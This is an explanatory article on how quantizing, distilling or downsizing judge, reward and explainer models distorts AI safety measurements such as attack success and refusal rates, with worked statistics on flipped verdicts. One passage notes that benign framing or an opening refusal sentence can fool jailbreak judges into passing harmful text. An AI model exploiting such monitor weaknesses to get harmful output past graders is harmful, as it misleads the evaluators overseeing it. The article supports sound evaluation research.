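# How compressing judge and explainer models distorts safety measurements

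## Judge, reward and explainer models, and how they are made cheaper

Many of the numbers in AI safety research, such as how often a chatbot complies with dangerous requests, come from other AI models. An evaluator may collect ten thousand replies from a chatbot, which is more than a team of people can read every time a new version comes out. So the evaluator has a second model judge the replies and counts its verdicts. A *measuring model* is any model whose output is used to measure another model.

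Judge, reward and explainer models cost money to run, so evaluators cut the cost by storing a model's weights at lower precision, training a small model to imitate it, or picking a cheaper model. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) lists judges and reward models among the first things practitioners compress, because these models score so many candidates. Evaluators usually check that accuracy on a benchmark barely changes. Whether that check is good enough depends on the model's inputs and outputs, and on what is computed from the outputs.

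### What goes in and what comes out

A judge (or grader) is a language model with written instructions for labelling, scoring or comparing replies. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as one. The judge's prompt contained a user's query and a chatbot's reply, with an instruction to assess only the reply, even if the query was harmful. The judge labelled the reply "safe" if it was a refusal or contained nothing unsafe, and "unsafe" otherwise. For example, if a user requests an email that impersonates a bank, "I can't help with that" is labelled safe and a finished draft is labelled unsafe. If the judge labels 18 of 200 such replies unsafe, the evaluator reports an *attack success rate* of 9%.

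A safety classifier does a similar job but is trained only for that job. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Meta's well-known Llama Guard series. The input is a user's message, with or without the chatbot's reply, and the output is the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed if unsafe by the categories of content that the text violates. Some classifiers also label refusals, including WildGuard, which *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used for its refusal labels. Counting such labels gives a *refusal rate*, the share of prompts that the chatbot declines. Evaluators want it high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones.

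A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number meant to reflect the reply's quality. Say that someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and that a clear warning scores 2.1 while a sloppy answer scores 1.4. The difference is the *margin*,

$$m = s_a - s_b = 2.1 - 1.4 = 0.7,$$

and its sign is the verdict: positive means that the model prefers reply *a*. The matching figure is *preference accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reply that a benchmark marks as better also gets the higher score. Shewale and colleagues used 2,985 such pairs from RewardBench, the standard benchmark. Preference accuracy describes the reward model itself. In daily use its scores mostly steer training or pick one reply out of many, so they shape what users see without appearing in any report. A judge that compares two replies has a margin too, which Shewale and colleagues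 compute from the raw scores it gives to the answers "A" and "B".

Interpretability researchers break a network's internal activity into features, units that become active on only some inputs. A large network has far too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model called the explainer reads passages on which a feature was active and writes a description. Given "jimmy the latch" and "get past the alarm", it might write "defeating physical security". A second model, the scorer, uses that description to predict which of a set of fresh passages activate the feature. If it is right on 16 of 20, the description has an *interpretability score* of 0.8 on the simplest metric. The score depends on both models, so compressing either one can change it.

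### Storing weights with fewer bits

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and developers normally store each one in 16 bits. *Quantization* stores them in fewer bits, often 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the weights have to be rounded coarsely. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026), a thesis on the energy use of quantized models, explains the usual method. A scale factor maps real numbers to integers, and each group of weights, typically 32 to 128 of them, has its own scale factor.

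The simplest recipe is round-to-nearest. Fedorov and colleagues write it, for the weights *w* in one group, as

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), -8, 7\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{7.5}$$

Here *s* is the group's scale, and clipping replaces any value outside the range −8 to 7 with the nearer endpoint. The computer stores the small integers and one *s* per group, and multiplies each integer by its group's *s* when the model runs.

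Take a group of four weights: 0.75, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. The largest is 0.75, so *s* = 0.75 / 7.5 = 0.1.

| Weight | Divided by *s* | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The first weight rounds to 8, one past the end of the grid, and clipping reduces it to 7. The last weight rounds to zero. If the four inputs to this neuron were all 1, its output would drop from 0.61 to 0.50. If the 0.75 were replaced with an outlier of 3.0, the scale would become 0.4, and both 0.14 and 0.04 would round to zero. Small groups help because a single large weight makes the grid too coarse only for its own group. In a real model, the errors of thousands of weights partly cancel, and the remaining error shifts the model's scores slightly.

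The names that turn up in studies of quantized graders mostly refer to different grids.

- INT4-RTN is the recipe above, round-to-nearest onto 16 evenly spaced levels. Shewale and colleagues use groups of 128 weights.
- NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, comes from *QLoRA* (2023). Its 16 levels follow the quantiles of a normal distribution, so they crowd around zero, where most weights lie. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the usual block as 64 weights per scale.
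- FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point number. In the layout that *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) adopts, one bit holds the sign, two the exponent and one the fraction, which makes the steps uneven. FP4 is also what the bitsandbytes library delivers to anyone who switches on 4-bit loading and changes nothing else; NF4 needs an explicit setting.
- GPTQ uses sample text to choose the rounding, so that each layer's output stays close to the original. Its result therefore depends partly on the sample.
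- 8-bit formats have 256 codes in place of 16. INT8 spaces them evenly and FP8 is the floating-point version. For the four weights above, INT8 would cut the step from 0.1 to about 0.006.

Quantization most reliably reduces memory use. Fedorov and colleagues shrank a classifier from 2.1 to 0.9 gigabytes by storing most of its layers at 4 bits. Energy use and speed improve less reliably, because a poor implementation can lose the gain by converting the weights back to higher precision. Basta found that quantized models save the most energy, relative to full precision, when inputs are long and outputs are short. This is typically true of judge models, which process a whole conversation and output one word.

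### Distillation and cheaper models

Quantization keeps the same model and blurs it. *Distillation* makes a new one. A large teacher model labels or scores a body of text, and the developer trains a smaller student to reproduce those outputs. The student can learn from the teacher's bare verdicts or from its full probabilities, which carry more information. With probabilities, the usual quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy between teacher and student,

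$$L = -\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(y),$$

where *y* runs over the possible labels. Suppose the teacher gives a reply an 80% chance of being unsafe. A student that says 60% has a loss of 0.59, and one that says 99% has a loss of 0.93. The minimum, 0.50, lies at exactly 80%. Training thus pulls the student towards the teacher's doubts as well as its verdicts. It pulls the student towards the teacher's mistakes too, because no human label enters this formula. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a classifier small enough for a phone, learned in this way from a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters.

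Evaluators often pick a smaller grader instead of compressing a larger one. The smaller grader may come from the same family as the model it replaces, such as a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters in place of one with 8 billion, or from another developer. A grader from another family may have a different boundary between safe and unsafe for reasons unrelated to its size.

Small models cost much less to use than large ones. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page recommends the company's small model for classification and other high-volume work, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40 for its most capable generally available model, 80 times as much. To grade 100,000 replies, at 1,000 tokens in and 50 tokens out for each, an evaluator would pay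 $12.50 with Haiku and $1,000 with Fable. A judge that reasons at length before answering costs more with either model. The gap narrows for very long transcripts, because Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens. In one discounted tier on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6 Astra costs $5 and $25, 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna at $0.05 and $0.25.

Evaluators who pay for a large model as a judge do not always get that model's verdict. Fable's safeguards route many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Opus models, and safety evaluation transcripts can be full of both subjects. Customers who use Anthropic's API have to configure this fallback themselves. An evaluator who does so could end up with a dataset graded partly by Fable and partly by Opus.

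### Measured model or measuring model

Studies of quantization and safety often compress the chatbot under test. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* did this and used Gemini as the grader. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* compressed the chatbot's cache, its working memory of the conversation so far, and used a classifier only to label the replies. If refusals fall in such an experiment, the chatbot has probably changed, provided that the grader is about equally accurate on replies produced with and without compression, which is worth checking. In the KV cache study, people labelled 200 pairs of replies without knowing which came from the compressed model, and replacing the classifier's labels with theirs changed the reported rates by at most 2 percentage points.

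Compressing the model that measures safety is a different experiment from compressing the model being tested. Suppose a 16-bit judge marks 90 of 1,000 saved replies as harmful, and its 4-bit version marks 120 of the same replies. The attack success rate rises from 9% to 12%, and the whole difference comes from the judge because the replies are identical. A study can also compress both models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses a 4-bit judge to grade 4-bit chatbots, with Llama Guard and human labels as further checks. Without outside labels, a change in the attack success rate in such a study could come from either the chatbots or the judge.

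### Three standards of comparison

A compressed grader's accuracy can only be measured against a chosen reference, which can be the same model before compression, a larger model, or human labels.

Comparing a compressed judge with its uncompressed version, the *reference judge*, isolates the effect of compression. A *flip* is a verdict that differs from the reference judge's. Shewale and colleagues use the 16-bit model as the reference judge to find out what quantization changes, without assuming that the 16-bit verdicts are correct. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for general language models on multiple-choice tests, and no quantized model reproduced all of its parent's decisions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a 2-bit version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with its parent at a Cohen's κ of only 0.545 (κ is agreement corrected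 for chance, and 1 is perfect).

A larger model is the convenient standard for checking a small grader that has no uncompressed version. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, had four judges, including GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, score the same 250 responses. The correlations between judges ranged from 0.863 to 0.903. Agreement with people was lower, at 0.820, even though the annotators only rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's judgments were, which is an easier test to pass than matching their own scores would have been.

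A quantized judge's measured agreement can depend on whether it is compared with human labels or with a stronger model. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied why language models give such similar answers, and used a quantized judge to decide whether generated texts were valid. The judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-FP8, a model with 35 billion parameters whose 8-bit weights take up roughly 35 gigabytes instead of 70. It received a question and an answer, and returned a short reason with scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The researchers turned these scores into a valid-or-invalid verdict with a threshold of 9. On 100 texts, the verdicts matched human labels 80.90% of the time. They matched GPT-5.4, a commercial model standing in for a stronger judge, 73.40% of the time.

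So this judge looks better when measured against human verdicts than against the larger model's. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report no comparison with its own 16-bit version, so rounding could account for many of the 19% of verdicts on which it disagreed with people, or for none of them. With only 100 texts, chance alone can move that figure by about 8 points either way. The judge was also rating the quality of prose, which may be easier or harder than recognizing harm.

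A compressed judge's agreement with its reference judge and its agreement with people constrain each other only loosely. Suppose the reference agrees with people on 85 of 100 replies, and the compressed judge agrees with the reference on 95. If there are only two labels, each of the five changed verdicts either corrects an error or introduces one, so the compressed judge may agree with people on as few as 80 replies or as many as 90. In practice, verdicts tend to change in both directions. When Shewale and colleagues applied INT4-RTN to a reward model with 3 billion parameters, 90 of its 2,985 verdicts changed, 50 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Accuracy against the benchmark's labels fell by only 0.34 percentage points.

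Two judge models can agree closely with each other and with a human labeller, yet still err in opposite directions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models for finance, used DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges, and they gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. DeepSeek agreed with a human labeller on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. But DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected, so DeepSeek would lower a reported pass rate and Claude would raise it.

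## How a grader's errors change a reported safety rate

A grader lowers the reported rate of harm when it misses a harmful reply and raises it when it flags a harmless one, so the net effect depends on how many of each error it makes. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly harmful replies that the grader flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of truly harmless replies that it passes.

Suppose that chatbot A gives harmful replies to 10% of an evaluator's test prompts and chatbot B to 8%. The evaluator does not know these true rates, and uses a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. Of 1,000 replies from A, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 900 harmless replies, which adds 18. The evaluator counts 113 flags and reports 11.3%. If π is the true harmful rate, the expected reported rate is

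$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,\pi + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi).$$

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same relation. Lee and colleagues also work out when the raw rate is too high and when it is too low. Misses and false alarms cancel exactly at a true rate of

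$$\pi^* = \frac{1-\mathrm{Sp}}{(1-\mathrm{Se})+(1-\mathrm{Sp})}.$$

The reported rate of harm is too high when the true rate is below this point, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above it. For the grader in the example, this point is 0.02/0.07, or about 29%. Both chatbots' true rates are below that, so their reported rates are too high.

A compressed grader with the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 0.75 would produce 75 correct flags and 18 false ones on A's replies, so the evaluator would report 9.3%. This is closer to the true rate than 11.3% because the grader's 25 misses and 18 false alarms mostly cancel, even though it misses five times as many harmful replies. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a compressed grader works.

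Real graders can differ much more than these two. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with human majority votes on 596 replies from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The ratio of the reported rate to the true rate equals the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it catches) divided by its precision (the share of its flags that are correct). For the classifier, with a precision of 0.835, this ratio is 1.17. For the weakest judge it is below 0.1, so an attack that succeeded half the time would appear to succeed less than 5% of the time.

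### Comparing two chatbots

Many evaluators care less about the rate itself than about which chatbot is safer. If the grader has the same error rates on both, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(\pi_A-\pi_B).$$

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this relation and describe the grader as a linear filter on the true gap. The factor in front is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. As long as *J* is positive, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. Here are the results for A and B, with specificity at 0.98 for every imperfect grader:

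| Sensitivity on A's replies | Sensitivity on B's replies | Reported rate for A | Reported rate for B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | Perfect grader | 10.0% | 8.0% | +2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.3% | 9.4% | +1.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 9.3% | 7.8% | +1.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 7.8% | 9.0% | −1.2 |

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 3,200 replies per chatbot with a perfect grader, 4,200 with a grader whose sensitivity is 0.95, and 5,800 with one whose sensitivity is 0.75. If the cheaper grader costs a small fraction as much per reply, using it on more replies can be worthwhile.

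In the last row, however, the grader misses 40% of A's harmful replies and only 10% of B's, so the more harmful chatbot looks safer. A smaller gap in sensitivity can also reverse the order. If the grader catches 95% of B's harmful replies, the order reverses once it catches fewer than about 76% of A's. Specificity matters much more, because over 90% of the replies are harmless. If the grader catches 95% of both chatbots' harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless replies, the order reverses when it wrongly flags just over 4% of B's.

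### Why error rates differ between chatbots

A judge's errors can favour one chatbot even when the judge doesn't know which chatbot wrote each reply. This happens if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of reply and one chatbot produces more of them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on the web. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the agents' real successes among the shortest records of their actions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they warn that length may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the judges would miss more of the successes of an agent that works in long sequences. If compression weakens a safety judge mostly on long replies, a chatbot that gives long harmful replies will look safer than it is.

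Style can have the same effect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that adding benign framing around an unchanged harmful text flipped language-model judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the start explained much of this. These were deliberate attacks on the judge, but a chatbot that habitually says "I can't recommend this" and then gives the instructions anyway might also be graded as safe.

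Replacing a large judge with a small one can also change which models grading errors favor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one language model's answers to mark those of others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. A weaker judge will therefore underrate some models that a stronger judge would overrate. These results are for questions with known answers and may not apply to judgments of harm.

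*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison that differential error reversed. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, still put Gemma 3 12B 11.5 points behind, although the two models are from the same family. This is a severe case, because both judges did badly on Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 and 0.18.

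A measured gap can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large graded the two models as 72.3% and 69.8% accurate, when their true accuracy was 33.4% and 30.8%. Yet the measured gap of 2.5 points nearly matched the true gap of 2.6. The judge's *J* was 0.14 to 0.18, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, it would have shrunk the gap to less than half a point. Fiedler attributes the match to biases that happened to cancel.

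### Why accuracy hides the problem

An evaluator who checks a compressed grader usually looks at its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. When sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the grader misses 25% of harmful replies instead of 5%, but its accuracy on A's replies falls only from 97.7% to 95.7%. Accuracy changes little because sensitivity gets a tenth of the weight, the same as the share of A's replies that are harmful.

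Accuracy is even less useful for detecting a reversal. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of replies from A and B, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.75 on both chatbots is right 95.9% of the time, and the grader with 0.60 on A and 0.90 on B is right 95.8%. Their pooled sensitivities are also close, at 75% and 73%, but the first grader preserves the order of the chatbots and the second reverses it. The evaluator has to compute the error rates for each chatbot separately.

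Collot and colleagues show how accuracy can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. On 1,000 labelled replies, 83 of which violated a policy, one judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable replies. A second judge caught only 57% of the violations but passed 92% of the acceptable replies, so its accuracy was higher, at 90% against 85%. Labelling every reply acceptable would have been more accurate than either judge, at 91.7%. Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.81 for the first judge and 0.75 for the second.

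That is the right choice for comparing models, because balanced accuracy rises and falls with *J*. It is wrong for reporting a raw rate, since the more sensitive judge flagged 196 of the 1,000 replies and its rival 116, when the correct number was 83. Balanced accuracy also cannot reveal differential error if the evaluator computes it once over all the models. In a simulation by Collot and colleagues, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation did not test differential error, however, because each judge had the same error rates on all the models it graded.

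### Random error, uniform bias and differential error

Grader errors matter in different ways depending on whether they average out and whether they fall equally on the things being compared.

- *Random error* changes individual verdicts but leaves the expected rate where it was, because misses and false alarms balance.
- *Uniform bias* moves the expected rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model or condition.
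- *Differential error* means that sensitivity or specificity differs between the models or conditions.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for telling these apart. The method fits a statistical model to the scores that people and AI graders give. It represents harshness toward everything as an overall grader effect, harshness toward one AI model in particular as an interaction between grader and AI model, and the remaining variation as noise. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated scores.

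Accidental flips do not always count as random error in this sense. Suppose a perfect grader develops a fault that flips 5% of its verdicts at random. Among 1,000 replies from A, it now misses 5 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A's reported rate rises from 10% to 14%, and B's rises from 8% to 12.2%. The flips produce a uniform bias because there are many more harmless replies to get wrong. Instability in a compressed judge leaves a reported rate roughly unchanged only if about as many verdicts flip in each direction.

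Adding test items reduces random error but not bias. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.75 gives A an expected rate of 9.3%. With 1,000 replies, the usual 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 11.1%, which includes the true rate of 10%. With 10,000 replies, it runs from about 8.7% to 9.9% and excludes the true rate, so the extra data make the evaluator more confident in a wrong number. More data also make the reversed ranking look more reliable. The false gap of 1.2 points is well within random error with 1,000 replies per chatbot, but it is statistically significant with 10,000.

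Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 test items and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, running the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The ordinary 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. Anyone who knows the error rates can invert the formula to correct the rate, but using one pair of error rates for every model does not remove differential error.

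Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably help. Ameur and colleagues point out that if the repeated verdicts on a reply are independent, voting makes a judge right more often if it is usually right, and wrong more often if it is usually wrong. Suppose the judge in the last row of the table has a 60% chance of catching each of A's harmful replies and a 90% chance for each of B's. Three votes raise these chances to 65% and 97%. False alarms nearly disappear, and the reported rates become 6.6% for A and 7.9% for B. A and B are still in the wrong order, and the gap between them is slightly wider.

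The consequences depend on what the evaluator wants to know:

| | Absolute rate | Ranking | Before-and-after comparison | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Right on average, less precise | Close pairs may swap by chance | Small changes are hard to see | Chance decides cases near the limit |
| Uniform bias | Too high or too low | Order stays, gaps shrink | Direction stays, change shrinks | The effective limit moves for everyone |
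| Differential error | Wrong by a different amount for each model | Order can reverse | A change can appear, vanish or reverse | Each model faces a different limit |

Changing the grader partway through is an especially easy way to spoil a before-and-after comparison. If an evaluator grades A with the 0.95 grader in spring and the 0.75 grader in autumn, the reported rate falls from 11.3% to 9.3% although A has not changed. Keeping one grader avoids this, but its errors may still vary between conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts.

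On 300 matched cases, the scorer found that a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. The reference rater found a rise of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. That rater was another language model, so the study shows that the two graders disagreed but not which was right. The range of false-alarm rates is also uncertain because it is based on 48 replies per prompt. The evidence is stronger for the 7.0-point gap between the graders' estimates of the effect, which has an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

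Pass thresholds turn a small bias into a yes-or-no decision. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study how to certify that a model's true failure rate is below a limit α when the judge is imperfect. The evaluator has to compare the judged rate with a converted limit,

$$\alpha' = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,\alpha,$$

which is the observed-rate formula with α in place of π. Suppose the limit is 10% and the evaluator forgets to convert it. With the 0.95 grader, models with true rates between 8.6% and 10% fail although they meet the standard. With the 0.75 grader, models with true rates up to about 11% pass. If the grader catches only 60% of a particular model's harmful replies, that model can pass with a true rate of up to 13.8%.

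## How 4-bit rounding changes individual verdicts

Rounding a reward model's weights to 4 bits can change 4% of its verdicts while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Shewale and colleagues found this by comparing 16-bit and 4-bit verdicts on the 2,985 RewardBench pairs. They tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and three general language models acting as judges. Six of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two to GRM, which has a different training recipe. The quantizers were NF4, FP4, INT4-RTN and GPTQ, though they did not test every model with all four.

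### Flips that cancel

The clearest case is Llama-3.2-1B, a Skywork reward model with 1 billion parameters. Its preference accuracy is 88.41% at 16 bits and 88.38% under NF4. Yet 119 verdicts differ between the two versions:

| | 4-bit verdict right | 4-bit verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit verdict right | 2,579 | 60 | 2,639 |
| 16-bit verdict wrong | 59 | 287 | 346 |
| Total | 2,638 | 347 | 2,985 |

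Accuracy depends only on the totals, which differ by a single pair. The flips are the 60 verdicts that changed for the worse and the 59 that changed for the better. *The Illusion of Equivalency* gives the general form of this table and proves that equal totals barely constrain the cells. If each version of a model is right on a share α of the items, the share on which both are right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60% accuracy, that range is 20% to 60%. The totals above are consistent with anywhere from 1 to 693 flips.

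Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observed this before the work on reward models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, they compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested them on ordinary question answering, such as MMLU's exam questions. Across seven tasks and six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Their count leaves out answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Including them would have raised the count by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests. These changes can't occur in a comparison of two replies, which has only one wrong option.

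The two kinds of flip balance because rounding flipped 17% of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong verdicts but only 2.3% of its right ones, and there were over seven times as many right verdicts to begin with. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in question answering and traced it to confidence. A model tends to be wrong on questions where it was nearly undecided, and a small disturbance can change its answer to those. On MMLU, the gap in probability between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A common 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

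The flips do not balance for the smallest reward model, Qwen3-0.6B. Under NF4, 133 of its verdicts changed for the worse and 71 for the better, and its accuracy fell by 2.08 percentage points. Its wrong verdicts still flipped at a higher rate than its correct ones, 19% against 5%, but there were too few of them to even out the counts. Under INT4-RTN, 258 verdicts changed for the worse and 110 for the better, and accuracy fell by almost 5 points. The change in accuracy is always the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs, so an accuracy check can detect flips only when there are more in one direction than the other.

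Here are the flip rates for all the reward models, with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Reward model | NF4 | FP4 | INT4-RTN | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83% (−2.08) | 12.26% (−5.49) | 12.33% (−4.96) | 7.67% (−2.78) |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-1B | 3.99% (−0.03) | 6.97% (−2.14) | 7.04% (−1.54) | 9.18% (−4.22) |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 3.58% (−0.97) | 5.43% (−2.61) | 6.20% (−3.32) | 4.49% (−1.47) |
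| GRM gemma2-2B | 2.95% (−0.60) | 4.56% (−1.47) | 4.99% (−0.84) | – |
| GRM Llama3.2-3B | 2.68% (−0.34) | 3.62% (−0.40) | 3.85% (−0.57) | – |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-3B | 2.38% (−0.90) | 3.55% (−1.54) | 3.02% (−0.34) | 2.85% (−1.31) |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 1.24% (−0.44) | 1.91% (−0.57) | 2.28% (−0.60) | 1.78% (−0.57) |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 1.21% (−0.20) | 1.41% (−0.13) | 1.61% (−0.74) | 1.11% (−0.10) |

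Shewale and colleagues call the usual accuracy check "close to blind", which is too strong for the smallest models. In 11 of the 12 cases involving models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, accuracy fell by more than chance would easily explain. It fell at least slightly in all 30 cases. But the size of the drop poorly predicts how many verdicts changed. Llama-3.2-1B lost less accuracy under NF4 than Qwen3-8B did under any quantizer, yet more than twice as many of its verdicts changed.

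They also conclude that the choice of quantizer matters more than the choice of model, but their table suggests the opposite. For any one model, the worst quantizer flips at most 2.3 times as many verdicts as the best. Under INT4-RTN, increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters cuts the number of flips by a factor of almost eight.

A more careful quantizer does not guarantee fewer flips either, because a verdict depends on how errors inside the network change the difference between two scores, not just on how large those errors are. In the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked in Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ's error was about a third of INT4-RTN's. GPTQ still flipped more of that model's verdicts, 9.18% against 7.04%.

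A flip may not matter if the model could barely separate the pair to begin with. Flips matter more when a reward model has to pick one reply out of many or reject a persuasive wrong answer. The 60 and 59 flips can be treated as random error in a reported figure only if they also balance within each group being compared.

### The chance that one verdict flips

Flips are not scattered evenly over the benchmark, and a simple formula describes roughly where they fall. Let *m* be the margin at 16 bits, here the score of the better reply minus the score of the worse one, so that a positive margin is a right verdict. Rounding the weights shifts both scores a little and changes the margin to

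$$\tilde{m} = m + \varepsilon.$$

Shewale and colleagues treat the change ε as random noise with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and assume that it does not depend on *m*. If *m* is positive, the verdict flips when ε is below −*m*. Dividing by σ turns ε into a standard normal variable, so this happens with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative margins, which gives

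$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

An evaluator can measure σ without human labels by scoring the same pairs with both versions and taking the standard deviation of the change in margin. For Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, σ was about 0.87 on half of the RewardBench pairs. If this model gives a pair a margin of 0.7, |*m*|/σ is 0.80 and the chance of a flip is Φ(−0.80), or 21%. With a margin of 2.6, less than four times as large, |*m*|/σ is 2.99 and a flip is about 150 times less likely, at 0.14%.

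Averaging the formula over all pairs gives the expected flip rate. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) works out what this average depends on when the noise is small. The setting there is a language model choosing its next word, but the result carries over to any margin with normal noise:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\rho(0)\,\sigma.$$

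Here ρ(0) is the density of absolute margins at zero, which measures how common near-ties are. If this density is 10% of pairs per unit of score and σ is 0.87, about 3.5% of verdicts flip. Doubling either the density or the noise doubles the number of flips. Verdicts with wide margins contribute almost nothing to the total.

The data broadly fit this picture. In all 30 reward-model cases, at least 88.9% of the flips were on pairs with a margin below 2σ. Flips were most common on the hardest parts of RewardBench. At 1 billion parameters, the flip rate reached 12% to 13% on adversarial instruction-following pairs, compared with low single digits on easy chat.

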